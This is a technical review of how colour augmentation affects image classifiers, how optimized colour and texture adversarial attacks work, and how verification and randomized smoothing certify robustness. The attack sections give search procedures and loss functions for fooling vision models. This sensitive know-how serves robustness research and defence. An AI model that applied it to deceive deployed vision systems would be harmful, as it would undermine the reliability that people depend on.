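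How much colour augmentation reduces accuracy on clean images depends on the classes as well as the size of the colour change. Turning a cat green doesn't make it look like another class, and cars already come in many colours. Birds, flowers and fruit are riskier because a modest change in hue can make one species look like a neighbouring one.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, measured how augmentation affects accuracy on each ImageNet class. Applying weak colour jitter to half of the training images (strength 0.1 for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue) raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy by only 0.1 points. Most classes gained, but a significant number lost accuracy. Stronger or more frequent jitter lowered the average. On a vision transformer, RandAugment similarly added about 0.5 points on average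 but lowered accuracy by about 4 points in a minority of classes.

Their main experiments used random cropping, but they suggest a remedy that may carry over to colour. A tight crop of a car can show only a wheel, so the network learns to label wheels as cars. The remedy is to crop the car images less, because the wheel images don't cause the confusion. Adjusting the cropping of a few such classes improved accuracy on the worst affected classes by 2.5 points. By the same logic, if a network mistakes limes for lemons, its training images of lemons should be recoloured less.

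Some of the measured losses come from counting valid predictions as errors. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one label, and stronger augmentation can change which valid label the network predicts. With the original labels, strong cropping lowered accuracy by more than 4 points in each of 83 classes. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted every valid label, only 37 classes lost that much.

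### Flowers and birds

*Planckian Jitter* reported larger losses in accuracy for networks trained without labels. The networks learned to match altered versions of the same CIFAR-100 image, as in SimCLR, and the researchers then fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal features. They tested these features on CIFAR-100 and on 102 kinds of flower, with every image reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

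| Colour changes during training | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Flower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Colour jitter and random greyscale | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| Colour jitter without greyscale | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Brightness and contrast only | 31.8% | 42.0% |
| Planckian jitter | 47.3% | 42.8% |

The standard combination of jitter and greyscale helped greatly on CIFAR-100 but lowered accuracy on flowers by 6.5 points. Greyscale accounts for both effects, since jitter without it scored about the same as no colour change. Still, hue and saturation changes seem to hurt on flowers, because adding them to brightness and contrast changes lowered accuracy by five points.

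The result for flowers reversed when the researchers repeated the comparison with larger pictures, using networks trained on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels. The standard combination reached 93.2%, against 90.3% for Planckian jitter. The researchers suggest that shape and texture are informative enough at this size for colour to add little. On 200 species of bird, Planckian jitter was slightly ahead, with 56.3% against 54.5%.

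These figures probably exaggerate the cost for an ordinary classifier. A network trained without labels can lose colour information that its matching task does not require, but training with labels favours keeping that information when colour helps separate the classes.

*InstructMixup* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on bird photographs and reached 80.6% accuracy with either AugMix or PixMix, so PixMix's stronger colour changes did no visible harm compared with AugMix's milder ones.

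### Training time and memory

AugMix's image operations add little computation, but its training schedule and consistency loss add a lot. The ImageNet result took 180 passes through the data, twice the standard 90, and the loss triples the number of images in each pass, so training takes about six times the computation of an ordinary run.

In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) needed 38 minutes per pass and 21 gigabytes of memory to train an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At that speed, 90 passes take about two and a half days, and six times the work would take about two weeks. Training on three versions of every image would require roughly 64 gigabytes unless the batches were smaller.

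PixMix has no consistency loss, so it avoids tripling the computation. Its 90 passes of fine-tuning would take about another two and a half days at the same speed, plus the time to alter the images. Both methods still need less computation per pass than adversarial training.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later tests with shorter training found smaller benefits from AugMix. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, for 50 passes through ImageNet. The corruption errors below are plain averages, not relative to AlexNet's. StyleAug is a style-transfer method similar in purpose to Stylized ImageNet.

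| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.5% | 69.4% |
| AugMix | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| RandAugment | 68.9% | 66.9% |
| PixMix | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| DeepAugment | 65.1% | 56.7% |
| StyleAug | 54.4% | 75.5% |

Here AugMix made almost no difference, and PixMix improved results on corrupted images but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. The short training schedule is a likely reason, since the PixMix paper notes that such methods may need more passes to converge. A small network also has less capacity to learn both altered and ordinary images. The ImageNet results come from a single run per method.

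Yoo and Yoon found that AugMix and PixMix each raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than five points. Most of that gain probably reflects a weak baseline, which reached only 90.3%. In the AugMix paper, the same type of Wide ResNet reached 94.8% with ordinary training.

Yang and colleagues tested larger networks on ImageNet. Their comparison includes TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation at a random strength to each image.

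| Network and training | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 24.3% | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 23.8% | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50, TrivialAugment | 23.3% | 70.3 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 19.3% | 66.5 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 16.0% | 53.6 |

The first three networks were trained for 90 epochs. AugMix lowered mean corruption error (mCE) by 3.9 points, compared with 12.2 in the original experiment. TrivialAugment did better on both measures, though its operations include brightness and contrast changes, which ImageNet-C also tests.

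The modern recipe combines TrivialAugment with Mixup and several other techniques, and trains for 600 passes over the training data. Changing the network from a ResNet-50 to the newer and larger ConvNeXt-base then improved mCE by 12.9 points, more than AugMix did in any of these experiments. A corruption score is therefore a poor measure of an augmentation's effect unless the network and training schedule stay the same.

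Yang and colleagues' own method favours internal features that stay stable when an image is corrupted. In ConvNeXt-base, the best of these networks, it reduced mean corruption error (mCE) from 53.6 to 50.7 but raised clean error from 16.0% to 17.1%.

Other recent methods do better on clean images than on corrupted ones. *$S^{2}$-FracMix* (2026) reached 82.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images and 53.8% on corrupted ones with a ResNet-18. In 2021, a Wide ResNet trained with PixMix reached 79.7% on clean images and 69.5% on corrupted ones. The networks differ, but the gap of almost 16 points on corrupted images suggests that newer augmentations have not made PixMix obsolete for handling corruption.

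## How an optimized colour or texture change is found

Colour attacks differ in the changes they permit and in how they search among them. Some apply one rule to every pixel, while others recolour separate regions. To search, some follow the classifier's gradients, and others only try random colours until one causes a misclassification.

### One function for every colour

ReColorAdv, the attack in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, changes an image with one function that maps every possible colour to a new one. Pixels of exactly the same orange, for example, all become redder by the same amount. Colour jitter also treats matching pixels alike, but it has only four settings for the whole image. ReColorAdv can make the oranges redder and the pale blues greener in the same image.

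The attack stores its function as a grid of points in colour space, with a new colour for each point. In RGB the grid has 25 points along each axis, or 15,625 in total. This gives the attack almost 47,000 adjustable numbers, about 15 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values. The attack still has less freedom than one that changes pixels individually, because pixels of the same colour must all change to the same new colour, and pixels of similar colours mostly change in similar ways.

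Most colours fall between grid points, so the attack uses trilinear interpolation, a weighted average over the eight surrounding points. The orange pixel from earlier has values 217, 118 and 33. Its red value lies 42% of the way from one grid value (212.5) to the next (223.1), and its green and blue values each lie 11% of the way between theirs. The grid point at the lower end of all three intervals therefore gets a weight of 0.58 × 0.89 × 0.89, or 0.46. The point with the higher red value but the same green and blue gets 0.34, and the other six share the remaining 0.20.

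Suppose the attack lowers green by 20 at the first of these points and by 10 at the second, and leaves the other six unchanged. The pixel's green value then falls by 0.46 × 20 + 0.34 × 10, which is about 12.6, and the pixel becomes 217, 105, 33.

In CIELUV, the grid has 16 points for lightness and 32 each for u\* and v\*. The lightness axis is coarser because, with more points on it, the attack sometimes gave light and dark shades of one colour very different tints, such as green for the light parts of a white car and purple for the dark parts.

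### Limits, loss and search

In RGB, each grid colour may move by at most 0.1 on each axis, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 25 out of 255, three times the usual limit for pixel attacks. In CIELUV the limit is 0.06, or 6% of the range of each axis. (The paper also gives this limit as 3 units of u\* and v\*, but its own scaling formula makes it 12.)

These changes are small compared with those made by augmentation. A jitter brightness factor of 0.6 lowers the orange pixel's red value by 87, far more than ReColorAdv's limit allows. The attack is effective because it fits a small recolouring to one image and one classifier.

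To find the recolouring, the attack minimizes a loss with two parts. Write $z_i$ for the classifier's raw score for class *i*, before it converts the scores to probabilities, and *y* for the correct class. Let $d_j$ be the colour shift at grid point *j*, and $N(j)$ the neighbouring grid points. The loss is

$$\max\Big(z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i,\;0\Big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j}\sum_{k\in N(j)}\lVert d_j-d_k\rVert_2$$

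The first part is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If the correct class, "cat", scores 5 and "dog" scores 3, this part equals 2, and it reaches zero once "dog" scores as high as "cat". (The paper prints the two scores in the reverse order, which would make this part zero for every correctly classified image.) The second part, weighted by λ = 0.05, is a smoothness penalty that grows when neighbouring grid points shift differently. After the first part reaches zero, only the penalty remains, so further steps only smooth the recolouring.

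The search is a form of PGD that adjusts the numbers in the grid. After 300 steps it keeps the recolouring with the lowest loss.

Against an undefended ResNet-32, a small network for CIFAR-10, this attack lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0% in CIELUV and to 5.9% in RGB. In a shorter test with 100 steps, a modified version of HSV was more damaging than CIELUV, with accuracy at 2.1% compared with 4.4%. Laidlaw and Feizi still preferred CIELUV because it matches human vision better.

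Removing colour from the images does not stop the attack. A second network converted every image to greyscale before classifying it, and its accuracy still fell from 88.3% to 4.1%. The conversion discards changes in hue that don't affect brightness, so changes in brightness must have been enough for the attack to work.

A later paper, *Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues, 2021), reported a much weaker result from the same kind of attack. It ran ReColorAdv in RGB against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, also with 92.2% clean accuracy, and the network's accuracy under attack was still 63.8%. The two papers' results for an adversarially trained network are nearly the same, at 75.1% and 74.9%. The difference on the undefended network probably comes from how the search was run, which is a reason to distrust high robust accuracy from a single implementation.

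Dia and colleagues also limited the recolouring to regions where the classifier was uncertain. This changed about 56% of the pixel values instead of nearly all of them, and the classifier's accuracy was only two percentage points higher, at 65.7%.

### Recolouring by region

ReColorAdv has to treat an orange cat and a sofa of the same orange alike. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, avoid this by first running a segmentation network, which divides the picture into regions such as wall, sky and person. Their attack then sets different rules for different regions:

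- People keep their original colours.
- Vegetation can become greener or yellower.
- Sky and water can move towards green or blue.
- Everything else, such as walls and curtains, can take any colour.

ColorFool works in Lab, a colour space related to CIELUV, with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. It keeps lightness fixed and applies random shifts along the other two axes, with larger shifts in later trials, until the classifier's prediction changes. The attack needs only the predicted class for each trial image, not gradients.

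Even so, it changed a ResNet-50's prediction on 91.7% of ImageNet images. Without the special rules that keep the colours of people, plants, sky and water natural, the figure was 94.8%, so the rules reduced the attack's success only slightly. The images altered to fool the ResNet-50 also changed a ResNet-18's prediction in 34.8% of cases and AlexNet's in 59.2%.

Random search probably does so well here because the permitted range is so wide. A wall can go from white to bright red, with no limit on how far its pixel values move. Shamsabadi and colleagues judged appearance with an automated quality score and did not test the images on people. The altered ImageNet photographs scored as well as the originals (5.24 against 5.23).

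### Colourization and texture transfer

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, used other neural networks to make large changes look natural. Their colour attack, cAdv, keeps only the lightness of a photograph and recolours it with a colourization network, which is trained to colour black-and-white photographs. The network's input can include hints, which are the true colours at a few chosen points. The attack adjusts the hints and their locations by gradient descent until the classifier predicts a wrong class chosen by the attacker.

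cAdv makes most of its colour changes in parts of the image where many colours are plausible, such as an umbrella, rather than on something like a grey road, which would look wrong in blue. It groups the image's colours into eight clusters and measures how confidently the colourization network predicts the colours in each. It then places 50 hints in the four clusters with the most predictable colours, which keeps those colours roughly unchanged.

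cAdv made an undefended ResNet-50 predict the attacker's chosen wrong class for 99.8% of images. On average, the most altered pixel value in an image changed by 45% of the full range, or about 114 out of 255, which is more than four times ReColorAdv's limit in RGB.

Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing the colourization network itself, without hints. The results looked unnatural, but they suggest which colours the classifier associates with each class. A picture altered to be classified as a golf cart took on an overall green tint, like the grass in most photographs of golf carts. When a picture of a car was altered to be classified as a tench, a freshwater fish, the road turned blue.

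Their texture attack, tAdv, borrows texture from a photograph of the class that the attacker wants the classifier to predict. Among the photographs of that class, it picks the one most similar to the victim image in a neural network's internal features. It then changes the victim's pixels to lower a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{texture}} + \beta\,L_{\text{class}}$$

The texture loss compares Gram matrices, which measure how often pairs of visual features occur together, regardless of where they are in the image. The class loss is the cross-entropy for the chosen wrong class. With α at 250 and no class loss, 25% of the images ended up in the wrong class. Adding the class loss with a weight of 0.0001 raised this to 99.9%. PixMix also adds foreign texture to an image, but it uses randomly chosen fractals that belong to no class.

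### The attacks in ImageNet-UA

Kaufmann and colleagues built attacks that need no second network. Each is an image effect whose numerical settings PGD adjusts within a limit. The table shows the five most relevant to colour and texture. The last column gives the share of attacked images that people labelled correctly, compared with 95.4% for unaltered images.

| Attack | What the search adjusts | Medium limit | Human accuracy |
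|---|---|---|---|
| HSV | Hue, saturation and value across the image | 0.03 | Not tested |
| Texture | How far the areas between black outlines fade to white | 0.03 | Not tested |
| Kaleidoscope | The colours of random polygons laid over the image, and the brightness of their borders | 0.1 | 93.0% |
| Glitch | Separate shifts of red, green and blue within horizontal bars of a greyed image | 0.05 | 80.2% |
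| Wood | A pattern of concentric rings, like wood grain, laid over the image | 0.05 | 91.4% |

The limits apply to different quantities, so a larger number does not mean a more visible attack. If hue is scaled from 0 to 1, the HSV limit of 0.03 is a hue rotation of about 11 degrees, less than a third of what colour jitter commonly allows. But jitter rotates every pixel's hue by the same angle, while the HSV attack can rotate the hues of a cat and the wall behind it in opposite directions.

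The Texture attack removes texture, unlike tAdv, which adds it. It uses an edge detector to find the outlines of objects, paints them black, and searches for how much to whiten each remaining pixel. At full strength, only a line drawing would be left. The attack directly tests whether a classifier can recognize objects by shape alone, which Stylized ImageNet was meant to teach.

These attacks work much better with gradients. A random search with 1,000 tries per image left average accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search lowered it to 7.2%. ColorFool succeeded with random draws, but it could give a wall any colour. With tighter limits, harmful settings are rarer and an attacker needs the gradient to find them.

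In the human test, four people labelled each image from a list of classes and could also mark it as too corrupted to judge. Their accuracy on Glitch was low mostly because they marked 16.0% of the images as corrupted or ambiguous. Only about 4% got a wrong label. Kaleidoscope and Wood lowered people's accuracy by only two to four points, so a classifier that fails on those images is missing something people can still see.

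### Attacks built on diffusion models

Many recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate images from noise by removing it step by step. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) credits DiffAttack as the first of these attacks. DiffAttack runs a diffusion model in reverse to turn a photograph into a latent, a compact code from which the model can rebuild it. It then computes the classifier's gradient back through the rebuilding process and uses it to change the latent instead of the pixels. An extra loss term preserves the layout by keeping the model's internal map of the scene close to the original.

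A small change to the code can alter colours, textures and edges together, with no limit on how much an individual pixel changes. *ScoreAdv* (2025) instead uses the classifier's gradient during generation, applying a small push after each denoising step. Diffusion has also been used when the attacker cannot see inside the target model, for transfer attacks in *IDATA* (2026) and for a black-box attack in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026).

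Newer attacks are not necessarily stronger. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks on the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs, targeting a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist small pixel changes. They also asked 346 people to rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real).

| Attack | Success rate | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images |
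|---|---|---|---|
| Random hue and saturation search | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

*Natural Color Fool*, a colour attack from 2022, recolours each region with colours that the same kind of object has in real scenes. It had twice the success rate of the best diffusion attack, but against this hardened network its images often had strong, implausible colours, and people rated them the least real of all. AdvPP, which balances causing a wrong prediction against keeping the image similar to the original, produced the most real-looking images but seldom fooled the classifier.

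### Natural appearance and recognition

The poor rating for cAdv conflicts with the original study. Bhattad and colleagues showed people an altered image and its original for three seconds and asked which was real. People chose the cAdv image 47.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They chose the image altered by an ordinary pixel attack only 33.2% of the time. That attack had been enlarged until its biggest changes averaged 35% of the range, but cAdv's changes were even larger.

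The conflict may arise because people in the newer study judged images one at a time instead of choosing between two after a brief look. The hardened network may also have forced cAdv to use more extreme colours, as Fazlija and colleagues suggest.

Neither study asked people to name the object, though whether they can still recognise it matters more for robustness than whether they notice the alteration. A classifier that calls a green cat a frog has made a mistake, because people can still see that it is a cat. It is less clear that the classifier is wrong on images from ACA, which searches a diffusion model's codes for natural-looking images. ACA's results only vaguely resembled the originals and often showed the main object in an abstract form, so people may no longer give some of its successful images the original label either.

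Automated scores are a poor substitute for human ratings. Natural Color Fool's images ranked best among those from the six attacks on a combination of eight automated scores, but people rated them the worst. A separate test covered 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original. Even the most reliable of these, which was also one of the eight scores, seldom had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings.

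This weakens the evidence that ReColorAdv's images look natural, since Laidlaw and Feizi measured visual change with a neural network. It is safer to assume that objects stay recognisable under ReColorAdv than under most of the other attacks, because ReColorAdv changes each RGB value by at most a tenth of its range and doesn't move outlines.

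## Why random colours seldom include the worst one

A network trained on random colours can learn to handle almost all of them and still fail on the few that an attacker needs. The argument has four steps:

1. Augmentation lowers the average loss over random colour changes.
2. If the changes that fool the network are rare, they barely affect this average.
3. An attacker can find rare changes by following the gradient.
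4. The attacker may also use changes that training never draws at all.

The training objective is to lower the average loss over random colour changes. The rest of the argument depends on how rare the harmful changes are and which changes the random draws can produce.

### The odds of drawing a harmful colour

Suppose that 1% of the allowed colour changes fool the network on a particular photograph. Ordinary ImageNet training makes 90 passes through the data, so with one random draw per pass, the chance of never drawing one of those changes is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. The table shows how quickly the odds worsen. It treats the harmful changes as fixed, although in practice they shift as the network learns.

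| Share of changes that fool the network | Chance that 90 draws miss them all | Chance that 1,000 draws miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 37% |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% |

In the last row, an attacker with 1,000 random tries succeeds 0.1% of the time. Training for 90 passes over all 1.2 million ImageNet photographs would draw 108 million random colour changes. About 108 of them would be harmful, almost all on different photographs.

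Rare failures also add little to the average loss that training minimises, so training may leave them uncorrected. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 90% under most colours and 10% under the harmful ones, for losses of 0.105 and 2.3. If 1% of colours are harmful, the average loss is 0.127 instead of 0.105, a noticeable increase that training would probably reduce. If one colour in a million is harmful, the worst-case loss is still 2.3, but the average rises by only about 0.000002. Raising the network's confidence on ordinary colours from 90% to 91% lowers the average loss by 0.011, about 5,000 times as much as correcting the rare failure would.

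### More settings make failures harder to hit

Harmful changes can be this rare because some attacks have many settings. Colour jitter has four, whereas ReColorAdv, which recolours an image through a grid of colours, has 46,875 adjustable numbers in RGB.

Suppose that in a simplified classifier, each setting can raise or lower the score of the correct class by up to one point, and the effects add up. With four settings, an attacker who knows the right directions lowers the score by four points, while a random draw typically moves it by about 1.2. With 46,875 settings, the attacker lowers it by 46,875 points, but a random draw typically moves it by only 125 because most of the random effects cancel out. For n settings, the attacker changes the score √(3n) times as much as a typical random draw, so the ratio grows from about 3.5 to 375.

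The real advantage is smaller, because ReColorAdv's smoothness penalty pushes neighbouring grid points to move similarly. If they moved in blocks of 5 by 5 by 5, only 375 independent numbers would remain, and the advantage would be about 34. Also, at most 8,192 of the 15,625 grid points can affect a given CIFAR-10 image, because it has 1,024 pixels and each depends on eight grid points.

Experiments with one or two settings fit this pattern. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) attacked ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with random changes and with searches that adapt to the network. When the attacker could change only brightness, accuracy was 44.4% under the random attack and only slightly lower, 42.6%, under the adaptive ones. When the attacker could also change contrast, accuracy was 21.0% under the random attack and less than half that, 9.6%, under the adaptive ones.

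Random search can be enough to fool a network when there are few settings and their ranges are wide. Hosseini and Poovendran's random changes of hue and saturation cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 5.7% without using gradients. Colour jitter would also often produce such easily found colours during training, so it is most promising against this kind of attack.

### Colours that training never draws

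Drawing more random colours does not help if the augmentation cannot produce the harmful one. If colour jitter makes oranges redder, it also moves blues towards green. ReColorAdv can make the oranges redder and the blues more violet in the same image, which jitter cannot do at any hue setting.

Jitter also makes larger changes than ReColorAdv allows, so neither method covers all of the other's colours. Jitter changes colours in four ways, while ReColorAdv can make thousands of kinds of small change. A network can therefore become very robust to jitter without training on most of the changes ReColorAdv can make.

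Training on random versions of ReColorAdv's own grid would make it possible to draw every recolouring that the attack allows. But the grid has thousands of settings, and random draws from such a large space are the least likely to include a harmful combination. Widening the range of an augmentation covers more recolourings but makes each one rarer.

### Random search against gradient search

In the comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues mentioned earlier, average accuracy was 74.1% after 1,000 random tries per image and 7.2% after gradient search. They do not name the network or dataset, but the most likely match is an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the same paper, which scores 95.8% on clean images and 7.4% under gradient search. The network cannot be their ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, because a single random draw already reduces that network's accuracy to 55.2%.

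If that is right, random search fooled the network in about 22% of cases and gradient search in about 89%, so 1,000 random tries missed three quarters of the failures. If 0.3% of the settings were harmful for an image, 1,000 independent draws would miss all of them only 5% of the time. For most of the images that random search missed, the harmful share was probably below 0.3%.

The gradient search also took less computation. On CIFAR-10, the eight attacks took 20 to 80 steps, or 50 on average. Even if each step takes three times as much computation as classifying an image once, the average attack takes less than a sixth as much as 1,000 random tries.

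These averages include attacks that have little to do with colour, such as one that warps the image. Results vary widely between attacks. The table shows how accurate an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 is under each one. The model classifies about 75% of clean images correctly. Snow, the only attack here not described earlier, adjusts the intensity of individual snowflakes laid over the image.

| Attack | One random setting | Optimized settings |
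|---|---|---|
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Wood | 55.7% | 6.3% |
| Glitch | 55.8% | 0.4% |
| Snow | 74.8% | 0.1% |

Almost any set of random polygons makes the network fail, so training on random Kaleidoscope images would constantly give it examples it gets wrong. Random snowflakes do almost no harm, although optimized ones do severe damage, so training on random snow would give the network few such examples. The benefit of random training therefore depends heavily on the attack, and a high score under random settings is weak evidence of robustness to the optimized version.

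### Learning from nearby colours

The arithmetic so far assumes that a network must see a harmful colour to learn it, but networks generalize. A network that recognizes a cat at two similar brightness levels will almost certainly recognize it at the levels in between.

Ninety random draws cover the range of a single setting well. Brightness factors drawn between 0.6 and 1.4, for example, would lie about 0.009 apart on average. With four settings, 90 draws are only enough to try about three values of each in every combination (3⁴ = 81). With 20 settings, trying every combination of just two values each would take more than a million draws.

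Generalization also tends to shrink the set of harmful changes without emptying it. In the pixel-noise experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for example, training on random noise helped against random noise but hardly at all against a gradient attack. Noise has thousands of free values, so the result is a reason for concern about attacks like ReColorAdv but much weaker evidence about a uniform tint.

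AugMix's consistency loss might help more, because it makes the model's response to colour flatter on average, and a completely flat response would leave an attacker nothing to find. A narrow dip can remain, though, because the loss compares only 360 altered copies of each photograph over AugMix's 180 passes through ImageNet. If 1% of possible changes are harmful, the chance that all 360 copies miss them is 3%. If one in a million is harmful, the chance is 99.96%.

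### Checking every colour

When a colour change has few possible settings, a defender can test them all instead of sampling. For example, shifting every pixel value up or down by the same amount, up to 40% of the full range, changes it by at most 102 levels out of 255. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so there are 205 versions to test, including the unchanged image.

Most settings are continuous, so a grid search can miss a failure between two tested hue angles, which is why Li and colleagues dismiss it. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving that the prediction is the same over a whole interval. A verifier computes bounds on the values inside the network that hold for every image in the interval, then checks that the original class scores highest even in the worst case.

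Colour changes are hard to verify because they move thousands of pixel values together. A verifier that lets each value vary separately must also allow for images that no hue shift could produce, so it raises many false alarms. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) introduced Semantify-NN, which puts the colour change in an extra layer in front of the network so that the verifier has to handle only one number, such as the hue angle.

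Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, made this faster by dividing the range into pieces. Their program, VeeP, uses its successes, failures and running times on earlier pieces to choose the size of the next one. They tested it on brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. With a 90-minute limit, VeeP verified on average 96% of the verifiable range in 29 minutes. Dividing the range into equal pieces covered 73% in 62 minutes.

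The 96% is the share of a network's safe range that VeeP finds, and that range may itself be narrow. VeeP is also slow, since at 29 minutes per image, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 200 days on one machine. The ImageNet experiments used AlexNet, which is much shallower than a ResNet-50. Splitting also becomes impractical with more settings, since four settings with ten pieces each make 10,000 combinations.

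### A guarantee from random draws

Random colour changes can give a worst-case guarantee if the classifier uses them during prediction as well as training. This technique, randomized smoothing, classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Earlier versions added noise to the pixels, and Li and colleagues extended the technique to changes such as brightness and contrast.

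A small set of harmful colours hardly affects an average over random colours, which weakens augmentation but helps smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds random shifts to the image it receives and takes a vote among the network's predictions. An attacker who finds the one brightness at which the network mistakes a cat for a dog therefore gains little, because the vote also includes predictions at other brightnesses.

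The guarantee depends on how brightness shifts combine. If the attacker adds *b* to every pixel value and the classifier then adds a random amount ε, the total shift is *b* + ε. The attacker can therefore only move the centre of the bell curve of random shifts, and for any network, a small move can change the vote shares only by a limited amount. Li and colleagues call a change resolvable if applying it twice is equivalent to applying it once with another setting (their definition adds some technical conditions).

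Let τ be the standard deviation of the random shifts, $p_A$ a lower limit on the winning class's share of the votes, and $p_B$ an upper limit on the runner-up's share. For brightness alone, their theorem guarantees the same winner for every shift *b* that satisfies

$$|b| < \frac{\tau}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre. A share of 0.9 becomes 1.28 and a share of 0.1 becomes −1.28.

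If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the vote shares are 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the certified radius is 0.1 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.26. So uniformly brightening or darkening the image by up to 65 levels out of 255 cannot change the answer. The radius would be 0.47 with shares of 0.99 and 0.01, and only 0.05 with shares of 0.6 and 0.4.

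The least favourable network for this example shows why the limit is exact. It outputs "cat" for every total shift below 0.256 and "dog" for every shift above it. On the original image, 90% of the random shifts fall below 0.256. If the attacker brightens the image by 0.2, only 61% of the total shifts do, but the majority vote is still "cat". If the attacker brightens it by 0.256, the bell curve is centred on the boundary and the vote is tied.

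Augmentation still matters here because the guarantee depends on the vote shares. Li and colleagues train the underlying network on randomly altered images and add a consistency term that rewards agreement between copies. Agreement across most random colours makes the vote more decisive, although it did not protect an ordinary classifier from a rare bad colour.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to classify correctly across the whole permitted range. Li and colleagues measured it on 500 images per dataset. The table compares it with accuracy under their adaptive attacks.

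| Permitted changes | Dataset | Ordinary network, attacked | Smoothed network, attacked | Smoothed network, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | CIFAR-10 | 42.6% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| Brightness ±40% | ImageNet | 18.4% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| Brightness and contrast, both ±40% | CIFAR-10 | 9.6% | 85.8% | 82.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, both ±40% | ImageNet | 0.0% | 68.4% | 61.4% |

An attack gives an upper estimate of worst-case accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower one. For brightness, the two are only 0.4 points apart, so a stronger attack could hardly lower the score. The smoothed ImageNet classifier for brightness was only slightly less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network, at 72.2% compared with 74.4%.

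The amount of randomness is a trade-off between certified accuracy and clean accuracy. For contrast changes on ImageNet, raising the standard deviation of the random settings from 0.3 to 0.5 increased certified accuracy from 58.4% to 65.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.6%.

Li and colleagues also tested AugMix. On the most severe CIFAR-10 corruptions, an AugMix network scored 65.6% and their smoothed network 67.4%. Against a combination of blur, sideways shifts, brightness and contrast, the AugMix network had a certified accuracy of 0.4% and the smoothed network 58.2%. A low certified accuracy does not prove that an attack would succeed, but these results show that networks with similar corruption scores can have very different guarantees. On ImageNet, AugMix scored higher on corruptions, 25.7% against 21.9%, but had no certified accuracy.

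### Limits of the guarantee

The certificate holds only with high probability, because the classifier estimates the vote shares from a sample. Li and colleagues use 100,000 random copies per image for brightness and contrast, with at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the winner's share. Even a unanimous vote shows only that the true share is above about 99.993%, which caps the radius at 3.8 standard deviations, or 0.76 in the example.

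Clipping is a more practical problem. The theorem requires brightness shifts to add up exactly, and Li and colleagues let pixel values go above white or below black. Ordinary image files clip those values. Brightening the orange pixel from earlier by 65 levels would raise its red value from 217 to 282, but the file stores 255, and darkening it by 65 then gives 190 instead of 217. The guarantee does not strictly cover an attacker who supplies such a file.

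*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) extends certificates to more colour changes, including gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a power and mainly lightens or darkens the middle tones. The method calculates how fast the vote share can change as a setting moves, then adds up the possible change along a path from the original image to the altered one.

On ImageNet, the new method certified 69% accuracy for brightness shifts of up to 40%, compared with 68% for the method of Li and colleagues. For brightness and contrast together, the figures were 62% and 59%. The new method also reached 62% for gamma and contrast together, a combination for which the paper reports no certificate from the earlier methods. These gains are modest, and the new method estimates some of its limits numerically, so its guarantees depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

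Adding settings can still make certification fail. Korzh and colleagues certified only 9% of images against contrast changes of up to 20% combined with position shifts of up to 25 pixels. Their method requires the correct class to receive at least half of the votes, but the random copies varied so much that it often received fewer.

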